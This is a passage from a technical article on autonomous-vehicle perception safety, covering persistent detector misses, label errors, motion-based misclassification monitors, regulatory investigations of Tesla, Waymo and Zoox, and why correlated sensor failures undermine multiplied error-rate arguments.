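With q = 0.001, p = 0.05 and n = 14, this comes to 0.001, or one encounter in a thousand. The miss rate per frame is q + (1 − q)p = 0.051, and the always-missed objects account for only 2 percent of the missed frames. An engineer who knows only this rate and raises it to the 14th power gets less than 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low by a factor of about 10¹⁵.

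| Frames n | Missed in all n frames (model) | Same, assuming independence | Share of still-missed objects that the detector never finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.0035 | 0.0026 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.0011 | 0.00013 | 89% |
| 4 | 0.0010 | 0.000007 | 99% |
| 14 | 0.0010 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | nearly 100% |

The last column is q ÷ P(n). After four frames, almost every object the detector has not yet found is one it will never find, so more frames help very little. One practical test is to plot the share of objects missed in all of their first n frames against n. If the misses are independent, the curve keeps falling steeply. If it flattens, its level is an estimate of q. Because q may be very small, estimating it takes far more encounters than measuring recall.

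Retraining can improve recall without reducing q, the share of objects missed in every frame. If it halves p, the per-frame miss rate for the other objects, to 0.025, recall rises from 94.9 to 97.4 percent, but P(14), the probability of missing an object in 14 consecutive frames, stays at 0.001. If retraining instead reduces q to zero, recall rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, which a development team could easily overlook.

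Real objects do not divide neatly into two groups, so suppose each object has its own miss probability pᵢ. Averaged over objects, the chance of n misses in a row is the mean of pᵢⁿ, which is never smaller than the nth power of the mean pᵢ. The two are equal only when all objects are equally hard, so otherwise the independence calculation underestimates the chance of a run of misses. For example, if one object in a hundred has a miss probability of 0.8 per frame, those objects add about 0.0004 to P(14). Frames a tenth of a second apart also show nearly the same view in the same light, which lengthens runs of misses further. The flat part of the measured curve includes these effects, which a calculation from p leaves out.

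A detector with q = 0.001 might miss one object in a thousand at random, or it might miss every object of one kind, such as trucks lying across the lane, that makes up a thousandth of the test encounters. In the second case, the overall q depends on how often the test route includes that kind of object, while q for that kind alone is 1. It is therefore more informative to compute q separately for each type of object, orientation and weather, and to stage encounters with the rare ones.

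### Objects that the labels leave out

All of these scores assume that the reference labels list every object. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022) checked this assumption in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, using driving data that commercial vendors had labeled by hand. They found errors in 32 of the 46 validation scenes of the Lyft dataset, and there were too many errors to count box by box. Some of the unlabeled objects were moving vehicles within 20 m of the car.

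The team also audited one 15-second scene from its own organization's data exhaustively and found 24 objects with no label in any frame. The same data, and possibly the same scene, included an unlabeled motorcycle close to the car, which other vehicles hid for all but a fraction of a second. Both the vendor and an earlier internal audit had missed it. One scene is not enough to estimate a rate for the whole dataset, and labeling may have improved since. Still, label errors are also mostly persistent misses. Across both datasets, the team found only one case in which labelers had marked an object but skipped it in a single frame, probably because a labeler who notices an object follows it through the whole clip.

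This biases the measurement of q. Suppose a test contains 10,000 objects, of which the detector always misses 10 and the labelers overlook 100. If the detector and the labelers have trouble seeing the same objects, the 100 might include 6 of the 10. The engineer then counts 4 always-missed objects among 9,900 labeled ones, which gives q = 0.0004 instead of 0.001. The detector finds the other 94 unlabeled objects, but they count as false detections. If the engineer raises the confidence threshold to remove them, the detector misses more real objects. Training can also make the detector miss more of the objects that the labelers missed, since a network trained on labels that omit the hidden motorcycle learns to treat such motorcycles as background.

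Fixy, a tool by Kang, Arechiga and their colleagues, finds missing labels by looking for consistent detections, whereas a runtime monitor looks for inconsistent ones. It runs a lidar detector over the recording, joins the boxes into tracks, keeps the tracks that overlap no human label, and ranks them by how typical their box volumes and speeds are. If the detector finds a truck-sized object that moves smoothly through many frames and no person labeled it, a label is probably missing. In the audited scene, 18 of the 24 unlabeled objects were among the top ten candidates for their class. On the Lyft data, 69 percent of the top ten candidates were real label errors, compared with at most 39 percent for an earlier consistency assertion.

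Fixy relies on detections, so it cannot reveal an object that its lidar detector also misses. Running it with the detector under test would recover missing labels for objects that this detector finds, but not for those it persistently misses. A detector that uses another sensor or other training data is a better choice, though it may also miss objects that people overlooked when labeling its training data.

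Automatic labeling has the same weakness, more severely. An offline model can use later frames, so if a distant object eventually comes close, the model can recognize it at 10 m and label it in earlier frames, when it was 100 m away. But if the offline model learned from the same data as the detector on the vehicle, it may not recognize the overturned truck at any distance. The detector then agrees with the labels in every frame, and the measured q is zero.

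Staged encounters avoid the problem because the testers place the trailer and know where it is. They can also vary the one factor they suspect, such as the angle of the trailer or the direction of the sun. Recordings from ordinary driving are still needed to find factors that nobody suspected.

### Trucks across the road, 2016 and 2019

Two fatal crashes in Florida show how a system can miss a kind of object because it was not designed to detect it. In May 2016, near Williston, a truck turned left across a highway in front of a Tesla Model S driving on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The car drove under the trailer at 74 mph (33 m/s), and its driver died. The NTSB found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, and that the system did not identify this one. The system neither warned the driver nor braked.

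In March 2019, in Delray Beach, a truck pulled out across a highway in front of a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot. This car also went under the trailer, at about 69 mph, and its driver died. According to the NTSB, the vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat. In both investigations, the board also faulted the truck drivers for failing to yield and the Tesla drivers for relying too much on the automation.

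A consistency check might have reacted to the inconsistent detections in 2019, but not to the truck in 2016 if the system never detected it. For crossing trucks, q was close to 1 in 2016, and anyone who had read the system's specification could have known this before the crash. Engineers can therefore begin searching for persistent misses with little effort by listing what a detector's design leaves out, and can then stage an encounter with each item on the list.

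Both cars had a radar as well as cameras. Tesla began to switch to cameras alone in mid-2021.

### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

When Tesla dropped radar, it introduced a degradation detection system meant to recognize when the cameras cannot see well enough and alert the driver. Like monitors that predict misses from a network's internal signals, it uses evidence other than the list of detections. It could help with persistent misses because an empty list is weak evidence of a clear road when the camera cannot see it.

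The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether the system works. Its inquiry concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable assistance system, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. The agency opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes and closed it on March 18, 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and airborne dust, in which one person died and one was injured.

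In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not recognize the conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency does not say how many crashes were of each kind, but a temporal check could have reacted only where FSD had tracked the vehicle and then lost it.

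Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to the agency. Its own analysis concluded that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, or that it may have affected the other six. The glare or dust that hides a car from the detector also degrades the images the system uses to recognize poor visibility, so the detector and the degradation detection can fail together.

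The nine crashes cannot be used to calculate a miss rate. Each involved a missed hazard and a driver who did not intervene in time, so encounters in which the driver braked in time are not counted. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. So the company's fleet data has the same kind of gaps as the labeled datasets.

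NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, to assess whether the system detects degradation and alerts drivers early enough for them to respond (NHTSA, 2026). Chakraborty (2026) reports in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* that the analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, and that the agency must complete it before it can seek a recall.

On July 2, 2026, the agency sent Tesla NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 requests. Several of them ask for what an engineer would need to score this monitor:

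- the conditions that the system cannot recognize;
- the time from the moment an obscured stretch comes into view until the system recognizes it, and from there until the driver gets an alert;
- the maximum distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare;
- the counts of true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the degradation detector, along with the number of fog, glare and dust examples in its training and test data.

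Coverage is the number of true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives, provided that the alarms came in time. Calculating it therefore requires the time intervals as well as the counts. Both depend on correct labels for the degraded scenes.

NHTSA also asks whether Tesla's changes to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real cases. It also asks about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If the driver does not notice an alarm, the miss is just as dangerous, even if the alarm counts as a success in the monitor's score.

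Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated August 6, extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of them, including the details of the individual crashes and the changes made to reduce false alarms. The extension did not cover the detector's counts. In early December 2026 the engineering analysis was still open, and NHTSA had announced no recall as a result of it.

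## Finding objects that keep the same wrong label

If the encounter scores from the previous section ignore class, they miss a stable misclassification, because the track starts on time and has no gaps. Engineers therefore also have to score the class over the whole encounter.

A wrong label tends to persist because its cause is still present in the next frame. For example, when a long coat hides most of a bicycle, a cyclist seen from behind resembles a walking person, and still does a tenth of a second later. Errors can also persist because a detector can only choose among the classes its designers gave it, so a person on a horse gets whichever class fits best, often the same one from every angle. A physical adversarial patch can make a wrong label persist too.

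### How voting settles a wavering label

Many misleading views make the detector's label switch back and forth between two classes. Planners work badly when an object's label keeps changing, so trackers often combine the labels along a track. The simplest method is a majority vote, which gives the track the class the detector has reported most often so far.

In this example, the car follows a cyclist for ten frames. P stands for pedestrian and C for cyclist, and a tie leaves the track's label unchanged.

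| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's label | P | C | P | P | C | P | P | C | P | P |
| Votes for P and C | 1–0 | 1–1 | 2–1 | 3–1 | 3–2 | 4–2 | 5–2 | 5–3 | 6–3 | 7–3 |
| Track's label | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |

The detector's label changes six times, so a check that forbids class changes would fire in frame 2 if it read that label. But a monitor placed after the tracker reads only the track's label, which never changes. For that monitor, the vote has turned a detectable error into a stable misclassification.

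Voting still helps on most objects. If the detector labels an object correctly in 70 percent of frames, independently each time, a majority vote over nine frames is right 90 percent of the time. If it labels the object correctly in only 30 percent of frames, the vote is right 10 percent of the time. Voting raises average accuracy as long as the easier objects are more common.

Muthivhi, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, measured the gain on video of wild animals, where a classifier often switches between species from frame to frame. They sampled bursts of four frames, one second apart, linked the detections with several trackers, and compared majority voting with probability fusion, which multiplies the class probabilities of successive frames. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for each method with its best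 tracker.

| Dataset | Single frames | Majority vote | Probability fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnimalTrack | 45.2 | 48.8 | 51.4 |
| MammAlps | 77.2 | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| SA-FARI | 22.3 | 23.5 | 24.3 |

Fusion removed about a fifth of the errors on MammAlps and 3 percent of them on SA-FARI. The rest remained, mostly because the classifier favored a wrong species over the whole burst. These proportions do not apply to driving, since road users are easier to classify than 99 species of animal, but combining frames also fails there when the classifier favors the wrong label over the whole sequence.

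Fusion can also make a weak error look certain. Suppose the detector gives the cyclist a probability of 0.6 for "pedestrian" and 0.4 for "cyclist" in all ten frames. Each frame multiplies the odds by 1.5, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58, so the fused probability of "pedestrian" is 98 percent. As Muthivhi and colleagues note, the calculation assumes that the frames are independent given the true class, but ten nearly identical views of the same coat are far from independent. A monitor that flags labels with a confidence below 0.7 would flag every frame but accept the fused result.

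Designers can keep the evidence by letting the monitor read the detector's labels before the tracker combines them. The monitor can then treat a 7 to 3 split as a warning. But a cyclist labeled correctly in seven frames out of ten also produces a 7 to 3 split, and in that case the vote has already corrected the label. A split may therefore justify slowing down or saving the recording, but seldom an emergency stop. If the detector labels the cyclist "pedestrian" in all ten frames, there is no split to warn the monitor.

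### A confusion matrix with one count per encounter

Engineers need reference labels and a confusion matrix to find objects that keep the same wrong label. A confusion matrix is a table with the true classes as rows and the reported classes as columns. It usually counts frames, so it doesn't separate brief errors from those that last a whole encounter. The matrix below counts each encounter once and has an extra column for objects whose label changed. Its numbers are invented.

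| True class | Encounters | Always "pedestrian" | Always "cyclist" | Always "vehicle" | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 500 | 471 | 4 | 0 | 25 |
| Cyclist | 200 | 9 | 158 | 1 | 32 |
| Vehicle | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 968 | 31 |

A class-change check can react only to encounters in the last column. Of the 42 cyclists with a wrong label at some point, 32 had a label that changed, so the check can cover at most 76 percent of them. The maximum is 97 percent for vehicles and 85 percent for all classes together. An assessor who sees only the combined figure would overrate the check for cyclists.

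The matrix is worth computing again from the labels that the planner receives. Suppose voting assigns "cyclist" to 26 of the 32 cyclists whose labels change, and "pedestrian" to the other 6. Correctly labeled cyclists rise from 158 to 184, or 92 percent, but stable misclassifications also rise from 10 to 16, and a class-change check on the voted labels detects none of these 16.

Three details decide whether the matrix is sound:

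- Engineers have to match detections to real objects by position alone. Scoring code that compares only boxes of the same class turns a mislabeled cyclist into one missed cyclist and one false pedestrian, and the link between the two disappears.
- The rows should include kinds of object that the detector has no class for, such as riders on horseback. Otherwise these encounters drop out of the count, although a wrong label is certain for them.
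- The period that counts is the time the car has to react. A label that is wrong for those 1.4 seconds and correct afterward belongs with the permanent errors.

### Searching for the kinds of object a model mislabels

When a model consistently labels nine cyclists as pedestrians, the cyclists may have nothing in common, or they may all be wearing long coats. An error slice is a group of similar cases on which a model fails unusually often, and several recent tools search for these groups automatically.

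*VISLIX* (2025) describes a tool that embeds each detector error, together with an area around it twice the size of the box, and looks for dense clusters. The surroundings can explain a mistake that the object alone does not. In one example, a false detection contains three barrels, and the wider view shows them in a motorcycle's sidecar. The sidecar moves with the barrels, so it would still be there to mislead the detector in the next frame. *HiBug2* (2025) instead searches for combinations of attributes associated with a high error rate.

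Clusters are hard to interpret, and lists of attributes handle relations such as "partly behind a parked car" poorly. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method from Apple, starts from written hypotheses instead. A language model lists situations likely to cause failures, such as "bicycle lying on the ground". A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, describes regions of sample images, and the language model turns recurring features into more hypotheses. The vision-language model then answers whether a hypothesis applies to each object or error, and its probabilities for "yes" and "no" become a score between 0 and 1. The method keeps a hypothesis if the error rate rises steeply enough with this score among objects that score above 0.5.

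Zhang and colleagues tested the method by running four detectors and a segmentation model on more than 12,000 images, including 3,769 from KITTI. Three researchers sorted the failures into 42 groups, and annotators spent 1,500 hours assigning individual errors to those groups. On the detection groups, GH-ESD had a precision of 0.73 in its top ten results, compared with 0.63 for the best earlier method.

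That is a useful gain for a tool that suggests where to look, but precision only counts how many of the top results are right, so a method can score well while missing whole groups. The benchmark is simpler than a real test drive because Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's output with the correct answer wherever an error belonged to none of the 42 groups. Some hypotheses will pass by chance, since the method looks for the steepest rise within short stretches of the ranking, which may hold as few as five cases. The team also tried a stricter version that requires a statistically significant correlation.

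For stable misclassifications, engineers can give such a tool one entry per encounter instead of one per frame, so that a single cyclist in view for 200 frames doesn't look like a pattern. They can then test each suggested group on new recordings or stage it on a track, as with persistent misses. If the tool suggests that riders in long coats are misclassified, for example, engineers can test this in an afternoon with a rider in a long coat.

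### Comparing the label with the movement

All of this work happens before deployment. During a drive, a monitor can test a constant label only against something other than earlier labels, since those all agree. Movement is the most useful candidate because the tracker already measures it and road users of different classes move differently. In a simple case like the 8 m/s "pedestrian" mentioned earlier, a maximum speed for each class would catch the error.

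Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, replaced such hand-written limits with a learned model. Their system, PercepGuard, works as follows:

1. The detector and tracker supply the object's class and, for each frame, its box in the camera image, described by the position of its center, its height and its width.
2. A recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier frames forward, updates the summary with each new box.
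3. From the summary, the network predicts a class. It receives neither the image nor the detector's class.
4. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard compares the two classes and raises an alarm if they differ.

Boxes in an image show movement only relative to the camera. The box of a car hardly moves when another car follows it at 30 mph, and neither does the box of a pedestrian in front of a stopped car. An attacker who makes the detector draw a tall, narrow box around the car ahead can therefore make both models label it "person". To prevent this, Man and colleagues also gave the network the following car's velocity and the object's relative velocity in each frame. It is implausible that a person would stay a constant distance ahead of a car doing 30 mph, so the network predicts "car" again.

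The paper's summary gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a detection rate of 99 percent against defense-aware attackers, who know about PercepGuard and try to fool it too. The two figures come from different tests:

| Test | Input | False alarms | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real driving video (BDD100K) | boxes | 5% | 86 to 99%, defense-aware, depending on patch size |
| Simulated driving (Carla) | boxes and velocities | 8% | 99%, defense-aware |
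| Physical tests with a screen or projector | boxes and the car's speed | not measured | 96% (43 of 45), all attacks |

With the largest patch, the 86 percent came from real video and the 99 percent from simulated video, so context may not account for all of the improvement. Context also gives an attacker a new target. When the simulated attacker could falsify the car's speed sensor along with the camera, detection fell to 85 percent. When it could falsify the lidar too, detection fell to 73 percent, lower than with boxes alone. Falsifying the camera and lidar without the speed sensor made little difference (98 percent), since the growth of a box already shows how fast the gap is closing.

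In physical tests, Man and colleagues mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a vehicle, or projected images onto it, and followed it with a camera in a campus garage and on a campus street. PercepGuard missed two attacks, both when the two vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. The researchers suggest that a human driver could handle such cases. That would not help a driverless car, but at 2 mph it can stop within a meter.

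The false-alarm rate is the larger obstacle to using the check on the road. The 5 percent rate applies to each tracked object, so with 20 objects in view and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Because a car could not brake for every alarm, a designer could restrict the check to objects in or near the car's path, or have the planner allow for both classes when an alarm occurs. The false-alarm rate rose to 17 percent when the team trained the network on simulated video and ran it on real video.

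PercepGuard needs about five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But both of their datasets have five frames a second, so the five frames in their tests spanned 0.8 seconds, more than half of the 1.4 seconds available in the trailer example. Objects also move much less in 0.17 seconds than in 0.8 seconds.

All the attacks made a vehicle look like a person, except those that displayed stop signs. The 99 percent is therefore not an estimate of PercepGuard's coverage of errors that arise without an attacker, such as the cyclist in the long coat. To estimate that, engineers would have to run PercepGuard on the encounters that the per-encounter matrix lists as always wrong.

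### Objects that stand still or move alike

A stationary object's box moves only because the car does, so its track gives the object's position and apparent size but not how it behaves. For example, a detector might label a person waiting at the curb "pole". The person's box is tall and narrow and moves as a pole's would, so the track is consistent with the label until the person steps into the road.

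At 15 m/s the car needs 26 m to stop. If the person steps out 26 m ahead and the system reacts only after five frames (half a second), the car travels another 7.5 m before it begins to respond and reaches the person at about 9.5 m/s. With the correct label, the planner could have slowed down before the person moved.

Fixed objects need checks on properties that don't change. Man and colleagues cite earlier work that checks whether a traffic sign's color, text and shape match each other. A stop sign, for example, has to be an octagon. Such rules suit signs because their designs come from a short official list, while poles, barriers and parked trailers have no such list.

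The check is also limited by classes that move alike. A cyclist riding at walking pace moves like a pedestrian, and a school bus moves like a truck, although drivers must stop for the bus when its red lights flash. Merging similar classes would reduce false alarms, but the check could no longer detect confusion within a merged class. A designer can find the risky pairs by comparing the detector's confusion matrix with one built for the motion model. If both confuse the same two classes, the check misses a stable misclassification between them.

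The comparison also relies on the system it monitors, because the detector draws the boxes. In the curb example, a detector that mistakes a person for a pole may draw a narrower box than it would if it had recognized the person, which makes the track fit the wrong label even better.

### The Waymo and Zoox recalls of 2026

Two recalls in 2026 involved driverless cars that failed to recognize part of a scene. In one of them, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles after its cars entered freeway construction zones in 13 events between April 11 and May 18. In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that the vehicles in the six Phoenix events "did not recognize and drove past ramp closure signs". In the other seven events, in the San Francisco Bay Area, vehicles drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo wrote that the software in those events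 put too much weight on avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. CBS News, in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, reported failed recognition in both states, although Waymo gave it only as a possible cause in California.

Waymo left the cause field in the filing blank. A vehicle that drives past a closure sign may have missed the sign, misclassified it, or classified it correctly without treating the ramp as closed.

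The software update addressed both of Waymo's explanations, and the company began resuming freeway driving on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo vehicles then entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued a new recall. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) quotes the company giving no cause beyond "unusual circumstances", and Waymo was still working on a remedy. With no more specific cause given, the autumn events are weak evidence about recognition, but they show that an update meant to improve recognition did not stop the vehicles from entering closed lanes.

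Zoox, another robotaxi company, recalled 105 vehicles in July because their software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044*, 2026). On June 20, an empty Zoox vehicle drove into a fire scene that was hidden by smoke and not marked off with cones, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox found no other similar events and released an update on July 15. Zoox left the cause blank in its filing, so the software may have reported nothing where the smoke was, or may have labeled the smoke as something else.

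An assessor at either company could settle these questions with a frame-by-frame record of the software's output, like the one the NTSB published for the Tempe crash.

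## Testing whether redundant sensors and models fail together

A second sensor or model can expose a persistent miss or a stable misclassification if it doesn't make the same error. Vehicles therefore often carry cameras, radar and lidar that cover the same area. Engineers group these into channels, each made up of one or more sensors and the software that turns their readings into detections. In safety arguments, engineers sometimes multiply the error rates of separate channels, which gives a very small combined rate. This is correct only if the channels err independently, so that a miss in one doesn't make a miss in another more likely.

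### The argument for multiplying error rates

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), writing for Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, want dangerous sensing mistakes to occur at most once in 10⁹ hours. Testing that rate directly would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving, so in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* they propose three subsystems that separate teams could build on different technologies, with a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous.

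The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each of the three subsystems misses independently with probability p, the vote misses with probability at most 3p², because there are three possible pairs. A false alarm also requires two subsystems to err, which adds another 3p². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume only that any two subsystems err together at most c times as often as independent ones would, which gives a bound of 6cp². If c is 1, the bound reaches 10⁻⁹ when p is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, so each subsystem needs only about 10⁵ hours of test data.

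They expect a small c because the sensors have different physical weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can confuse it, and a camera has the opposite strengths. Camera and lidar both suffer in fog, heavy rain and snow, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect them to make different mistakes, with the camera missing real objects and the lidar reporting ghosts, which are reflections from particles in the air. They add that these ghosts make the car drive slowly in fog, so an unnecessary emergency stop does little harm.

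Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, made a similar calculation at Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. Weast assumes a camera-only subsystem and a radar-and-lidar subsystem that each fail dangerously once in 10⁴ hours. If each hour is one trial, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or one joint failure in 10⁸ hours. This is ten times less often than Weast's goal of once in 10⁷ hours.

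Mobileye still uses the argument. On its website, it divides perception into the same two subsystems and multiplies their miss probabilities to get the probability of missing a critical object. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, each subsystem builds its own full model of the surroundings, and the company has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. Mobileye expects this separation to cut the validation data from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. In Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, chief executive Amnon Shashua compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment.

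The separation helps because mud on a camera lens leaves the radar and lidar working. But the phone comparison also shows that separate systems can still fail from a shared cause. The two phones rarely crash together because they run different software, yet both lose their connection when the same cell tower fails.

The claim about fog is open to doubt in the same way. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists weakened signals in fog and rain among lidar's vulnerabilities. If the lidar therefore reports neither a parked car nor a ghost, nothing prompts the planner to slow down.

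Redundancy also helps only with properties that both sensors can measure. A lidar cannot detect the color of a traffic light, so its data cannot show that a camera has mistaken red for green. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, call such sensors complementary and leave them out of their calculations.

### How correlation changes the product

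The correlation coefficient ρ measures how far two channels are from independence. Give each channel a variable that is 1 when it misses and 0 when it doesn't. The ordinary correlation of these two variables is ρ. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the channels always miss together. If both channels miss with probability p, then

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the product from the independence argument. The second is the covariance of the two variables, which soon becomes the larger term when p is small. The table applies the formula to Weast's subsystems, with p = 10⁻⁴ per hour.

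| Correlation ρ | Probability per hour that both miss | Hours between joint misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 100 million |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 |
| 0.6 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between the two subsystems' failures, the system misses Weast's goal by a factor of ten. At 0.6, adding the second subsystem lengthens the time between dangerous misses from 10,000 hours to only 17,000.

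Berk and colleagues point out that, for rare errors, ρ is approximately the probability that one sensor errs when the other has erred. At ρ = 0.01, channel B catches about 99 of every 100 objects that channel A misses. Channel B would be an excellent backup, but joint misses would still occur at a hundred times the product of the two error rates.

The factor c in Mobileye's argument is therefore a stronger assumption than it looks. If c is 10, which seems to allow a good deal of dependence, the bound 6cp² requires p to be about 4 × 10⁻⁶. When one subsystem misses a danger, the other may then miss it with a probability of at most cp, or 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the backup has to catch at least 99.996 percent of the dangers the first one misses. The correlation ρ has to stay below 0.00004.

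The same quantity limits a monitor that compares the two channels. A cross-sensor check can react to a miss in channel A only if channel B detects the object, and the probability of that is

P(B detects, given that A misses) = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)

When misses are rare, a check between two channels can cover at most about 1 − ρ of the misses in either channel, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the correlation is 0.6, the check can cover at most 40 percent of them, whatever tolerances its designers choose.

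### Three sensors and a vote

With more than two sensors, the pairwise formula isn't enough, because the result also depends on how often three or more err together. Berk and colleagues use the beta-binomial model. It gives every moment its own level of difficulty, drawn at random from a beta distribution with mean p. Given that difficulty, the sensors err independently. In most moments the difficulty is close to zero, and in a few it is high for all of them at once, which is where the correlation comes from. The probability that exactly k of n sensors err is

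P(k of n) = C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) ÷ B(α, β), with α = p(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sensors out of n, and B is the beta function, which any statistics package can compute.

Their numerical example has three identical lidars or radars that take a reading every 0.05 seconds. Each makes a dangerous error once in 10⁷ hours, and the system fails when at least two err in the same reading. With independent errors, the system would fail 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times per hour. This is once in about 20,000 times the age of the universe, which no physical system could achieve. With a correlation of only 0.00001, the rate rises to about 3 × 10⁻¹² per hour, seven million times higher. (For correlations this small, Berk and colleagues had to switch to a related model for numerical reasons.)

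When each sensor's error rate p is much smaller than ρ, the beta-binomial model for three sensors simplifies. At least two err with probability p × ρ(3 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ), and all three err with probability p × 2ρ² ÷ (1 + ρ). The table shows both probabilities as a share of p.

| Correlation ρ | At least two of three err | All three err |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 10% |
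| 0.6 | 90% | 45% |

At a correlation of 0.6, a majority vote among three sensors removes only a tenth of the errors. If the vehicle instead reacted whenever any sensor reported an object, it would miss an object only when all three sensors did. But it would also react to every false detection from any sensor, up to three times as many as with one sensor.

Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018), in *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen*, a German paper on validating perception, calculate how low each sensor's error rate must be for a two-out-of-three vote to reach a target of 10⁻⁹ errors per hour. With independent errors, 1.5 × 10⁻³ errors per hour is enough. By the simplified formula above, a correlation of 0.01 lowers the permitted rate to about 3.4 × 10⁻⁸, a factor of 44,000. They expect sensors with different physical principles to be only weakly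 dependent, and they leave measuring that dependence to future research.

They also warn that the beta-binomial model cannot represent some extreme kinds of dependence, and persistent misses are likely to be one of them. Suppose three sensors always miss the same few objects and otherwise err independently. If the misses of any two sensors have a correlation of 0.01, these objects account for 1 percent of each sensor's misses, so all three miss together at 1 percent of the single-sensor rate. The beta-binomial model, fitted to the same pair, predicts 0.02 percent, 50 times too low. An assessor who has measured only pairs of sensors therefore can't tell how much a third one adds.

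### Programs and networks that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption in N-version programming, where separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs, written by students at two universities, that decided from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They ran each program on one million random inputs. Every program was right more than 99 percent of the time, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 126.

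Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ be the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both programs fail on a random input is

P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

Unless every input is equally hard, the variance in difficulty across inputs is positive, and the probability that two independently written programs both fail is greater than the product of their failure rates.

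The same formula applies to sensors and weather. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1 percent of objects in clear weather and 20 percent in fog, and their misses are independent within each condition. If 1 percent of encounters occur in fog, each sensor misses 0.3 percent of all objects. Multiplying the two overall rates gives about 9 joint misses per million encounters, but the correct figure is 401, of which 400 occur in fog. The correlation between the sensors' misses over all encounters is 0.13, due entirely to the weather.

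For two channels of different design, the covariance of their difficulties replaces the variance. This covariance is negative if one channel does well where the other does badly, and joint misses are then rarer than they would be if the channels failed independently. Mobileye pairs cameras with radar to get this effect, which may work for rain but cannot work for an object that is hard for both channels.

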